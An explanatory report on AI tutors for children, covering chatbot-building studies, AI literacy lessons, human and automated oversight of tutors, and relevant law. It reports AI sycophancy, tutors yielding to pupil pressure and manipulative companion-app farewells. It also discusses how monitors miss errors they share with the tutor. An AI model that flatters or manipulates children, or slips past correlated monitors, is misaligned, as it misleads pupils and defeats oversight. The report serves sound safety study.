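Building a chatbot might teach children more than using one. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports on 115 American pupils aged about 8 to 18 who made chatbots in a summer programme, a camp or an online course. They wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and used sliders from 1 (low) to 3 (high) to set traits such as how confident it sounded and how openly it explained its limits.

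| Age of the builders | Average confidence setting | Average transparency setting |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 to 9 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10 to 13 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14 to 18 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger pupils made their chatbots sound more confident, while the oldest made theirs more open about their limits. This fits the experiments in which children come to value admissions of ignorance only when they are older, but the three age groups also had different lessons and teachers, which may explain the difference.

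The 10- to 13-year-olds made 34 chatbots about hobbies and entertainment, and designed ten to give wrong or nonsensical answers. Some of the children still called these chatbots trustworthy. One pupil had designed one of two chatbots to give wrong answers, but called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do.

This standard makes some sense, since people do call a machine reliable when it does its job. But it is dangerous to apply to a tutor that someone else has built. If the maker wants to keep children online, a tutor that makes them feel guilty about leaving is also doing what it was meant to do. To apply the standard safely, a child would have to know the maker's purpose, which manipulation hides.

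The platform also gave pupils false answers without telling them. It graded each pupil's instructions for clarity, detail and coherence, and if any grade was low, it rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. It stopped doing this once the pupil improved the instructions. Ozturk and colleagues wanted pupils to encounter plausible mistakes, but they do not report how many pupils noticed them.

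This set-up may have taught some pupils to overestimate how much telling a chatbot to be correct improves its accuracy. One pupil, whose chatbot kept making things up, added a rule telling it to double-check its information and said that this "helped a lot". The rule may have helped only because the platform stopped inserting false answers once the rules were clearer. Telling a real chatbot to be correct is much less effective, and a pupil who expects it to work may check the chatbot's answers less.

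Other pupils learned, more usefully, that a chatbot's manner is a setting. One turned up the confidence of a chatbot that was meant to be wrong, because it had to sound sure of itself, but chose medium confidence for a study helper so that it would accept correction. A high-school pupil likewise found that a very confident, assertive chatbot would not admit a mistake, while a moderate one corrected itself when challenged. Neither pupil seems to have challenged a moderate chatbot when it was right, which would have shown whether it also accepted wrong corrections.

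### Do lessons about AI solve the problem?

People often propose *AI literacy*, an understanding of how AI works and fails and how to use it well, as the answer to children's misplaced trust. After the chatbot-building course, the older pupils said they knew more about AI and its tendency to make things up. But many pupils who had learned about this tendency still built chatbots that sounded as confident as possible, and pupils' reports of their own understanding are weak evidence of what they will do.

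The best evidence that a lesson can change behaviour comes from a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave some classes a two-hour workshop. It covered how language models write and why they go wrong, and pupils practised judging answers and improving questions. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 from other classes, all aged 13 to 15, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions were good, and half left out information the chatbot needed.

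| What pupils did | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down a poor suggestion | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Turned down a good suggestion | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Used a poor suggestion, then asked a follow-up question | 59.2% | 27.9% |

If rejecting a poor suggestion counts as a hit and rejecting a good one as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the workshop pupils' verdicts on the chatbot's answers also differed more between the two kinds of question, and that result was statistically reliable. These pupils asked about twice as many follow-up questions and scored modestly higher on the problems. They therefore appear to have become somewhat better judges, as well as more demanding.

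Which classes got the workshop depended on timetables, and 27 of the pupils who attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed to begin with. More importantly, the poor suggestions mostly led to vague or incomplete answers. A pupil can tell that an answer is vague by comparing it with what she wanted to know, even if she knows little science. Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach pupils to check facts against other sources or to recognise sycophancy.

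According to a University of Warwick summary of one study, an AI literacy lesson for high-school seniors in Estonia did not significantly reduce their reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect suggestions, but it did make them more likely to reject correct ones. The lesson therefore left them slightly worse judges than before.

Lessons about AI can therefore teach pupils to ask better questions and press for fuller answers, but not whether 3/8 is larger than 1/3. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge and thinking habits did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did, so a school that wants to know whether its lessons work should test whether pupils can spot wrong answers.

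### Giving pupils something to check against

The simplest design has pupils commit to an answer before they see the tutor's. The pupils in the robot maths lessons and the AI Puzzlers players both did this, and both groups caught many mistakes when they had solved the problem themselves. But the robot study compared pupils who could solve a problem with pupils who had tried and could not, so it does not show how much trying helped. To find out, researchers would need to have half the pupils write down an answer first and let the other half go straight to the tutor.

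Attempting a question before seeing the tutor's answer takes time, and pupils whose own answer is wrong will object to many correct ones. These mistaken objections matter less in a lesson than in an inspection, because they show the tutor what the pupil has misunderstood. The bigger problem is that a pupil may give way even when she is right, as the girl in the fractions lesson did after attempting the question herself. A better tutor would settle any disagreement before marking her answer, perhaps by asking her to shade three eighths of one bar and one third of another.

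Shading the bars is a worked check, a short procedure that tests an answer without relying on the tutor's word. The zorpie experiments suggest that even four-year-olds will use a check if it is quick and in front of them. But they may not look for one unprompted. Orticio and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers rarely sought more evidence when what they had seen conflicted with what someone told them. The pupil or a separate program has to carry out the check, because a language model that draws the bars itself may draw them to match its mistake. Most comments on an essay can't be checked this way.

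A tutor can link its factual claims to a textbook. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which explanations led people to trust an AI's suggestions whether they were right or wrong, while sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without sources, people often miss a chatbot's mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. On average, they were slightly more confident in those 9 answers than in the right ones they had accepted.

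The adults who had a textbook alongside the faulty statistics chatbot showed that having a source nearby is not enough. A link would probably work better if it opened the relevant paragraph beside the tutor's answer, so that the pupil could compare them without searching. Even then, she would have to read the paragraph and notice whether it differed from the answer, which would be hard for a weak reader.

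A product can also use a second model to help pupils check answers. The chatbot-building platform had one tool that sent a reply to a separate model, which reviewed each claim, and another that showed two models' answers to the same question side by side. Ozturk and colleagues did not measure whether either tool helped pupils find mistakes.

How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the tutor. Suppose the two models are each wrong on 20 answers in 1,000, and on 10 of these they give the same wrong answer. They will then disagree 20 times, and the tutor will be wrong in 10 of those cases. Comparing them would catch only half of the tutor's mistakes, but half of the alarms would be correct, compared with about 3% of those raised by pupils who had not solved the problem. Two copies of the same model might share nearly all their mistakes, and if they shared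 all of them, the comparison would catch nothing.

When two models disagree, the pupil also has nothing to check their answers against. Like a child whose informants disagree, she needs to know which one has been right before. She could learn this if the product showed her, after each disagreement, which model was right.

She may not learn to manage without the second model, though. In a month-long study described by the MIT Media Lab, 67 people judged news items, some of them fake, and then discussed them with an AI chatbot. The chatbot helped them spot misinformation at the time, but they did not necessarily get better at spotting it alone, and some got worse the more they used the chatbot. A school that adds a fact-checking tool to its tutor should occasionally switch the tool off to see which errors its pupils still catch.

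## Who can check the tutor when the child cannot?

Nobody can check an AI tutor well on their own. A teacher knows the subject but sees few of the messages, while a developer can see every message but may measure the wrong things. Automated monitors can also read every message but tend to miss the same mistakes as the tutor. Exams that pupils sit without help have revealed the clearest harm so far.

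### Supervising a system that knows more than you do

Many people, like a pupil with an AI tutor, now have to judge the work of AI systems that are better at it than they are. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such systems *scalable oversight*. In one method, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. In another, a model criticises an answer so that a person can see its flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which such criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. These methods are still mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in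 production.

In a school, somebody nearby usually knows the answer, which is an advantage AI researchers often lack. Researchers sometimes test oversight by "sandwiching" a model between people who know less than it does and experts who know more. The first group supervises the model, and the experts then mark the results. A pupil, a tutor and a teacher are already in this order. In most school subjects, the difficulty is applying the teacher's knowledge to the right message in time.

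The easiest way to check a tutor is to ask its users whether it helped, but their ratings are weak evidence if they can't judge its answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which adults classified samples with advice from a biased AI. Those who followed the bad advice most also tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Perhaps the bad advice felt helpful, or perhaps people who liked the AI followed it more readily. Over 80% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors, so even users who know that a system makes mistakes may be poor judges of it.

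### Better practice, worse exam results

The best example from a school comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), earlier titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

In autumn 2023, researchers ran four 90-minute maths sessions with each of about 50 classes at a Turkish high school, covering nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised it and sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give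 hints instead of answers.

The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of pupils without one.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, without help | How pupils thought they had done in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% | – |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | No worse than pupils without AI |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | Better than pupils without AI |

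GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points out of 100. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. A simpler comparison the researchers had planned in advance gave a loss of 3.5 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

Pupils with GPT Base did not notice the harm and thought they had learned as much as pupils without it. When asked how much exam time they would give up for the AI's help, the GPT Base group offered about two minutes more than pupils without AI, and the GPT Tutor group nearly four minutes more. A school that judged the chatbots by practice scores or pupils' opinions would have kept both.

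Checking the tutor's answers against a key would not have revealed the main problem either. GPT Base solved only 51% of the practice problems correctly, but its mistakes do not seem to explain the exam results. On problems where its reasoning was often wrong, pupils got lower practice scores but did not do detectably worse on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were copying its answers and learning little from them, whether or not the answers were right. A model from 2026 would solve far more of these problems, but pupils could still copy its answers.

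### What each checker can see

External oversight can come from several people and programs, and each has a different view of the tutor.

| Checker | What it sees | When | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher approving each message | The draft and the conversation | Before the pupil | Faults in drafts that look fine at a glance |
| Class teacher | A summary, perhaps a few chats | Afterwards, if at all | Faults on one pupil's screen |
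| Parent | The child's habits, mood and homework | During or afterwards | Errors in subjects they have forgotten |
| Developer | All messages, instructions and records | Before and after release | Faults it does not measure |
| Automated monitor | Every message | Before or after the pupil | Mistakes that the tutor's model also makes |
| Independent tester | The product, and logs if the developer shares them | At the time of the test | Effects of later updates |
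| Incident reports | Conversations that worried someone | Afterwards | Anything nobody noticed |

### Teachers who read every message

The most thorough check is for a teacher to approve each message before the pupil sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial of this by Google and the maths platform Eedi, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. When pupils made a mistake, some got only pre-written hints. The platform connected the others, at random each time, either to one of 17 experienced tutors or to LearnLM, with one of the same tutors checking its drafts.

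The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. They later found five factual errors among the drafts they had changed, all small. In one, LearnLM seems to have misquoted a pupil who had correctly said that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 3. Tutors stepped in far more often over pacing, which accounted for 44% of their edits. LearnLM would keep asking pupils to explain a correct answer when they wanted to move on. Tutors who sensed the pupils' frustration caught this problem, which a check against an answer key would miss.

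Pupils did at least as well with the supervised model as with a human tutor. After getting help, 93% corrected their mistake with LearnLM, 91% with a human and 65% with a pre-written hint. On the next topic, 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2% respectively answered the first question correctly. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 12.4. Because a tutor checked every message, the trial can't show how well LearnLM would have taught alone. Its makers also caution that history and literature often lack the precise answers and known misconceptions found in maths.

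### What an approval rate can hide

Teachers using another system approved drafts at almost the same rate. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI-drafted comments on students' short answers, mostly in chemistry and computer science. The 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite each draft, and they sent 77.8% unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds of their drafts or more.

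The half of teachers who edited no drafts may still have read them, since many teachers handled only a few. If every teacher had a 22% chance of editing each draft, one who saw three would have a 47% chance of editing none (0.778³). Teachers had also marked the answers as right or wrong before the AI wrote anything, so the drafts started from their judgement. When teachers edited, they often cut long explanations down to short corrections, which may make a comment clearer or remove the part students learn from.

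An approval rate can't show whether the drafts were good or the reviewers were careless. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who approves every wrong draft will have an approval rate at most two percentage points higher than one who catches them all. To tell the two apart, someone has to slip in drafts they know are wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, did something close to this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers said had come from either a colleague or an AI. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The page listed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark before giving their own.

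When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Those who thought an AI had given it ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away. When the mark was too generous, teachers' beliefs about its source made no detectable difference, and both groups were off by nearly two points. Teachers left a good part of an obvious error in place, whoever they thought had made it.

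The tutor in the fractions lesson made a harsh mistake of this kind when it marked the girl's right answer wrong. A teacher who saw only the tutor's mark might well leave it unchanged. Teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology seemed to defer to the AI most, although the differences between groups were uncertain. A school might otherwise pick these teachers to supervise its tutor.

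Attention is also hard to sustain. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites research by Skitka and colleagues on operators who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The operators missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to report, almost always followed its wrong instructions, and did worse overall than operators with no aid. A teacher who has approved 200 good messages in a row is in a similar position. Some teachers may not look closely even at material they request themselves. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a Turkish trial with 193 teachers. The researcher Alp Sungu suggested afterwards that teachers were using AI output in place of their own work "with very minimal interaction".

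Pupils can sometimes show teachers which of an AI's marks to check. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary pupils questioned marks from an AI, especially when its comments were positive but the grade was low, and teachers stepped in to explain. But pupils have little reason to question a mark that is too high, so their complaints would mostly alert teachers to marks that are too low.

### Parents

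Parents are often the only adults nearby when a child does homework, but a well-written explanation gives them few clues about whether it is right. Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, asked 116 parents to rate advice about children's medication, sleep and diet. An expert wrote some of the texts, and ChatGPT wrote the others under an expert's supervision. Parents rated the two about equally for expertise and morality. Where their ratings differed, they found ChatGPT's text more trustworthy and accurate, and were more willing to rely on it.

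The study shows that parents could not use the quality of the writing to tell how much expertise lay behind it. A parent reading a tutor's explanation of photosynthesis has the same difficulty unless she remembers some biology. The study does not show parents missing errors, because an expert had supervised ChatGPT and the researchers did not ask parents to guess who had written the texts.

Parents may still notice that a child stays up late talking to the tutor or gets upset when it is unavailable. They can also ask the child to close the laptop and do one more problem, which is a small version of the exam that showed the weakness of GPT Base. Parents don't need to understand AI to do this, but they do need an answer to compare with. They also need to know that the child uses a chatbot, and many parents of teenagers don't.

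### Developers and simulated pupils

Only the developer can test a tutor before any child uses it, and it can also see the tutor's hidden instructions and every pupil's record. But it will find only the faults it looks for. OpenAI's automated tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, did not measure sycophancy. A developer also has a commercial reason to choose measures that make its product look good, such as practice scores.

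Simulated pupils make it easy to test a tutor for a particular fault. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) recommends such tests before a tutor enters a classroom. It treats the 14% rate at which two models gave way to pressure in EduFrameTrap as a warning sign, not an estimate of what happens in lessons. It also advises against relying on a single overall score because the models were vulnerable to different kinds of pressure.

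A scripted pupil can be much easier for a tutor to handle than a real child. In the Scratch lessons, the voice tutor missed nearly four times the share of mistakes that it had missed when a researcher tested it in a quiet room. Simulated pupils should therefore sound like real ones, with half-finished sentences, spelling mistakes and long silences. A tutor that fails with tidy scripts isn't ready for children, but one that passes may still fail in a noisy classroom.

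### Why automated monitors miss the same mistakes

A second AI system can read every message, which no teacher could do. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) tested a program that reviews a tutor's feedback before the student sees it and can have the tutor try again. When it was given only instructions, the reviewer agreed with human experts only to a limited extent on the subtler aspects of quality. It did better after being trained on examples that people had marked, but the researchers still advise against using it to replace a teacher's judgement.

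A monitor that is itself a language model may miss the tutor's mistakes, because language models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to err in the same way if they were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models improved. So as tutors make fewer mistakes, monitors may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

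*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested how well pairs of models judge whether statements are true, using 15 models from five families. On average, 13.3% of the false statements were accepted by both models in a pair. Reading the models' internal activity with small programs called probes cut this to 9.1%. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, but their errors overlapped at least as much. Pairing models from different families made their errors less similar, but both models still accepted some of the same false statements.

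Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that when eight of ten AI judges agree, some may just share a blind spot. In the experiment with pairs of models, errors had a correlation of about 0.25. If ten judges' errors were correlated to that degree, averaging their verdicts would be about as informative as averaging three independent ones:

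10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.25) = 3.1

However many such judges a developer added, they would never be worth more than four.

Using a different kind of program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors, even when the researchers warned them about two likely causes. Both types also tended to give lower marks than people did. That could be a problem if other teachers behave like the Greek ones, who corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague.

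Monitors are still useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose a tutor sends 1,000 messages, 20 of them wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A teacher who read the 67 flagged messages would find 18 of the 20 mistakes. The two the monitor missed are probably the most plausible, so people should also read a random sample of the messages it passed. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the passed messages are wrong.

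The developer must also decide who receives the warning. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second AI watches a conversation and privately advises the user when another AI seems to be manipulating them, but it cannot block messages. An adult can weigh that advice, whereas a child would have to decide which of two AIs to believe. A tutor's monitor should therefore hold back doubtful messages or alert an adult.

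### Independent testers and incident reports

Independent testers can look for faults that a developer would prefer not to find. For example, university researchers built EduFrameTrap and counted the manipulative farewells of companion apps, while the LearnLM trial came from the companies behind the model and the platform. But outsiders usually test the public version of a product, and cannot see a school's instructions to the tutor or the tutor's record of a pupil unless somebody shares them.

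Whoever checks the tutor also has to choose a measure, and expert opinion may not be the right one. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared parts of tutoring conversations without knowing which tutor was human, and most preferred the AI on several measures of teaching quality. Their preference is good evidence that the AI wrote like a good tutor but, like pupils' enthusiasm for GPT Tutor, it does not show that pupils learned more.

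Test results also go out of date when the model behind a tutor changes. OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the replacement within about a week, so a school that tested a tutor in September may be using a different version by January. A test report should name the exact version tested, and the tester should repeat the most important tests after each update.

Incident reports come from real use, so they can reveal problems that no tester thought of. To be useful, a report should include the whole conversation, the model version, the hidden instructions and the pupil's record at the time. Without these, the developer may type in the same question, get a good answer and close the case.

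A single child's objection is weak evidence when mistakes are rare, but a developer can pool objections from many children. Suppose 50 pupils who could not solve a problem see the same explanation, and each has a 64% chance of flagging it if it is wrong and a 44% chance if it is right, the rates in the robot maths lessons. If the developer investigates whenever at least 29 of the 50 object, it will catch about 85% of wrong explanations and investigate about 3% of right ones. With a tutor that is wrong 2% of the time, about a third of the investigated explanations would be wrong, compared with 3% of those flagged by any one pupil. This assumes that pupils judge independently. Because an adaptive tutor rarely shows 50 pupils the same words, the developer would also need to group explanations that make the same point.

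### How to audit a tutor that adapts

Because an adaptive tutor changes with each pupil, an audit needs to cover different kinds of pupil. A good way to start is to sample real conversations separately by age and attainment. A simple random sample of them would come mostly from the heaviest users, who may be older or more confident than the pupils at greatest risk.

Auditors need a large sample to find rare faults. If a fault occurs in 1% of conversations, they must read 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating this for every combination of four age groups and three levels of attainment takes 3,588 conversations. At five minutes each, one person would need about eight working weeks to read them. Some conversations with known faults should be mixed in to measure how many the auditors catch. The audit could also hide that an AI wrote the messages, given how that label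 affected the Greek teachers.

Real conversations won't cover every misconception, so auditors also need to plant some. One scripted pupil could say hesitantly that 1/3 is larger than 3/8 because thirds are bigger pieces, and another could give the right answer just as hesitantly. The tutor should correct only the first. The second pupil is needed because a tutor that contradicted everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. With both, auditors can calculate the tutor's hit rate and false-alarm rate, as researchers do for children.

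Each script needs many runs because a model's replies vary. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base ten times for the answer to each of their 57 problems, and the share of wrong answers differed greatly between problems. If a tutor mishandles a script in one run out of ten, a tester will probably miss the fault in a single run and needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Auditors should also give the tutor the same work under different pupil names, backgrounds or records, and compare its replies. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) examines AI feedback on writing for biases like those of human teachers, who sometimes give pupils from minority groups more praise and less useful criticism. A pupil could not discover such a bias herself, because she sees only her own feedback.

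Some differences in how a tutor treats pupils are deliberate. In the Eedi trial, LearnLM had hidden instructions to help pupils with high predicted scores with more advanced concepts, and to use "brief, simple language" with those whose predicted score was below 50%. That may be good teaching, but it makes a wrong prediction more harmful. Auditors can test how quickly a tutor recovers from a wrong prediction by giving a scripted pupil an undeserved low record and then having the pupil answer well.

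In the fractions lesson, they might find that the tutor's mistake left the girl's estimated chance of having mastered the topic at 16% instead of 87%. With the same method and figures, one right answer would bring the estimate to 46%, a second to 79% and a third to 94%. She would need three right answers to make up for one mistaken mark, and more if the tutor gave less weight to the easier questions she was now getting.

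The last part of the audit is a test without the tutor, ideally some weeks later. Bastani and colleagues gave their exam in the same session as the practice, and the Eedi trial measured progress to the next topic on the same day, so neither measured what pupils remembered later. The test also needs a comparison group that learned the material another way, because pupils who use a tutor for a term will improve at something anyway.

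Such a test requires many pupils because exam scores can vary widely. In the Turkish study, the standard deviation was 28 points, so researchers would need about 410 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one from GPT Base. They would need fewer if they adjusted for earlier grades, but more if they assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to each group. One school can rarely run a test of this size, but a developer or a group of schools could.

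### What it costs, and who reads the chats

Having people approve every message takes a lot of staff time. If 30 pupils each receive 20 messages in an hour-long lesson and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each message, the reading takes 100 minutes, so the class would need two reviewers who did nothing else. The human tutors in the Eedi trial thought LearnLM's drafts saved them work, and 82% picked supporting several pupils at once as its most useful feature, but the trial could not measure how much time they saved. For a school choosing between an unsupervised tutor and none, approving every message is probably practical only for small groups or the youngest pupils.

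A sampling audit costs much less per pupil when a tutor has many users, because auditors need to read hardly more transcripts for a million users than for ten thousand. The developer, or schools acting together, should therefore pay for it. A single school could still run a small version by testing the tutor with a few planted misconceptions each term and giving pupils a short test without laptops.

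The harder objection is that an adult who checks the tutor also watches the child. A pupil may like an AI tutor because she can ask it a basic question without her teacher or classmates hearing. If she learns that her teacher reads everything, she may stop asking, or type what she thinks the teacher wants to see. The transcripts would then also be worse evidence about the tutor. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recommends that primary teachers check a maths chatbot's accuracy and also review its logs to assess pupils' thinking. Both aims are reasonable, but the second gives pupils a reason to be guarded.

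Much of this harm is avoidable if the checks focus on the tutor. Scripted pupils involve no real child's data, so auditors should use them first for the most private subjects, such as how a tutor treats someone who says she is lonely. Readers from outside the school can review samples of real conversations with the names removed, and they need a pupil's age and attainment but not her location. A pupil may still be identifiable without her name, for example if she describes her family in an essay. If another company runs the monitor, that company also gets a copy of what children write, which is a reason to limit how long anyone keeps it.

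An adult does need to know who wrote some messages, such as one in which a child says that somebody is hurting her. The school should handle these separately from the audit and tell pupils how it does so. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* recommends that chatbots discussing treatment with young patients begin by saying that the doctor can read the conversation. It also recommends letting patients over 16, and younger ones who can make their own medical decisions, keep details from their parents. A homework chat is usually less sensitive than a medical one, but a pupil should also know who can read it before she types anything.

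## What does the law require of AI tutors used by children?

As of December 2026, no major rule in the European Union, England or the United States clearly requires anyone to check that a homework tutor's answers are right. The law is stricter about manipulation and children's data. The most detailed expectations for AI tutors appear in non-binding guidance.

Suppose a ten-year-old tells her tutor that the fraction with the smaller bottom number is always larger, and the tutor keeps agreeing for a month. Her rule works whenever the top numbers match, so questions like "1/3 or 1/8?" will never expose the mistake. But across all pairs of unequal fractions below one with different bottom numbers, the rule is wrong exactly half the time. For every pair where it works, such as 1/3 and 1/8, subtracting each fraction from one gives a pair where it fails, in this case 2/3 and 7/8. She enjoys the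 lessons and has no reason to complain, so she will stay wrong unless someone else checks what she is learning.

### Who must test the tutor

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as *high-risk*. A company that sells one must test it, reduce its risks, state how accurate it is and monitor it after release. The company must also consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s. For educational systems, the company does the official assessment itself, with no outside inspector.

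Four educational uses are high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "evaluating learning outcomes" narrowly. They include *summative* evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and leave out *formative* evaluation, which helps a pupil improve. Tutoring systems that give feedback and adjust the difficulty of exercises are therefore not high-risk, although they seem to evaluate learning outcomes each time they judge an answer. Tools that pupils choose to use themselves are not high-risk either, unless they lead to a recognised credential.

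A tutor can easily lose this exemption. In one of the Commission's examples, a learning assistant writes a report at the end of each unit, and the teacher uses the report to help decide grades. That assistant is high-risk even though it mostly gives ordinary feedback.

The draft also fits poorly with the Act, which covers evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". That wording seems to describe adaptive tutors. The draft treats a system as high-risk if it uses a pupil's current skills to determine her next training module, but not if it adjusts the difficulty of her materials. A tutor that decides when she moves from comparing fractions to adding them could fit either description.

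*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Commission's guidelines will stay non-binding even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for educational systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

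England has more specific expectations. In *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated in January 2026, the Department for Education expects suppliers to test products with a diverse and realistic range of users, and to test each new version or model before release. These tests address two weaknesses of current testing, since scripted pupils are easier to teach than real ones and a tutor's model can change during a school year. Suppliers should also support their claims with evidence and publish a plan for assessing the product's effects on children's development. The standards do not explicitly ask anyone to measure how often a tutor's answers are right, and the closest expectation is that a product should "consistently perform as intended".

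The standards do not bind suppliers or schools. Some sections overlap with binding laws, such as the Online Safety Act, which requires certain AI services to assess the risk of illegal content and content harmful to children. Neither category includes a wrong explanation of fractions. A school could make the standards binding on a supplier by writing them into their contract, though it might then have fewer products to choose from. When the department published the update, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools did not yet meet it.

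In its guidance on AI and children, revised in December 2025, UNICEF asks governments and companies to make AI safe for children and supportive of their development, but the guidance isn't binding. In the United States, the main federal rule on children's use of online services protects their data and doesn't cover how well a product teaches.

### Who must supervise it

The AI Act's human-oversight rules require a company to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An organisation that uses the system, such as a school, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

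This duty will take effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties, so it may not apply to most tutors. It also doesn't cover private use at home, because the Act does not make private users responsible for overseeing the AI they use. When a ten-year-old uses a tutor for her homework at home, neither she nor her parents are its designated overseers, and nobody else is.

Under the English standards, a product should record pupils' messages and its own replies, and alert staff to harmful content or signs that a child may be in danger. Teachers should also receive data on how long pupils use the product, how much personal and emotional information they each share, and how often they ask it to think for them (*cognitive offloading* in the standards).

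The girl with the wrong rule fully satisfies these measures because she attempts every question herself, shares nothing personal and logs off after twenty minutes. Her teacher could read every report the standards call for and still not learn that she has misunderstood fractions.

In the United States, the rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of a stricter version of the rule. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, they now need parents' consent before using children's data for targeted advertising or disclosing it to third parties, but a school district can still consent in parents' place if the data is used only for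 educational purposes. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) did not add this school exception to the rule's text, because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own rules on student records.

A parent or district that consents doesn't have to look at any of the conversations afterwards. Some states have gone further and regulated schools' use of AI. Ohio, for example, required its districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but a district can have a policy without asking anyone to check what a tutor tells its pupils.

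### What influence on children is forbidden

Since February 2025, the AI Act's bans have applied to every AI system, high-risk or not. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's amendments, confirms that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force. One ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age. A system breaks this ban only if it materially distorts a child's behaviour, or is intended to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

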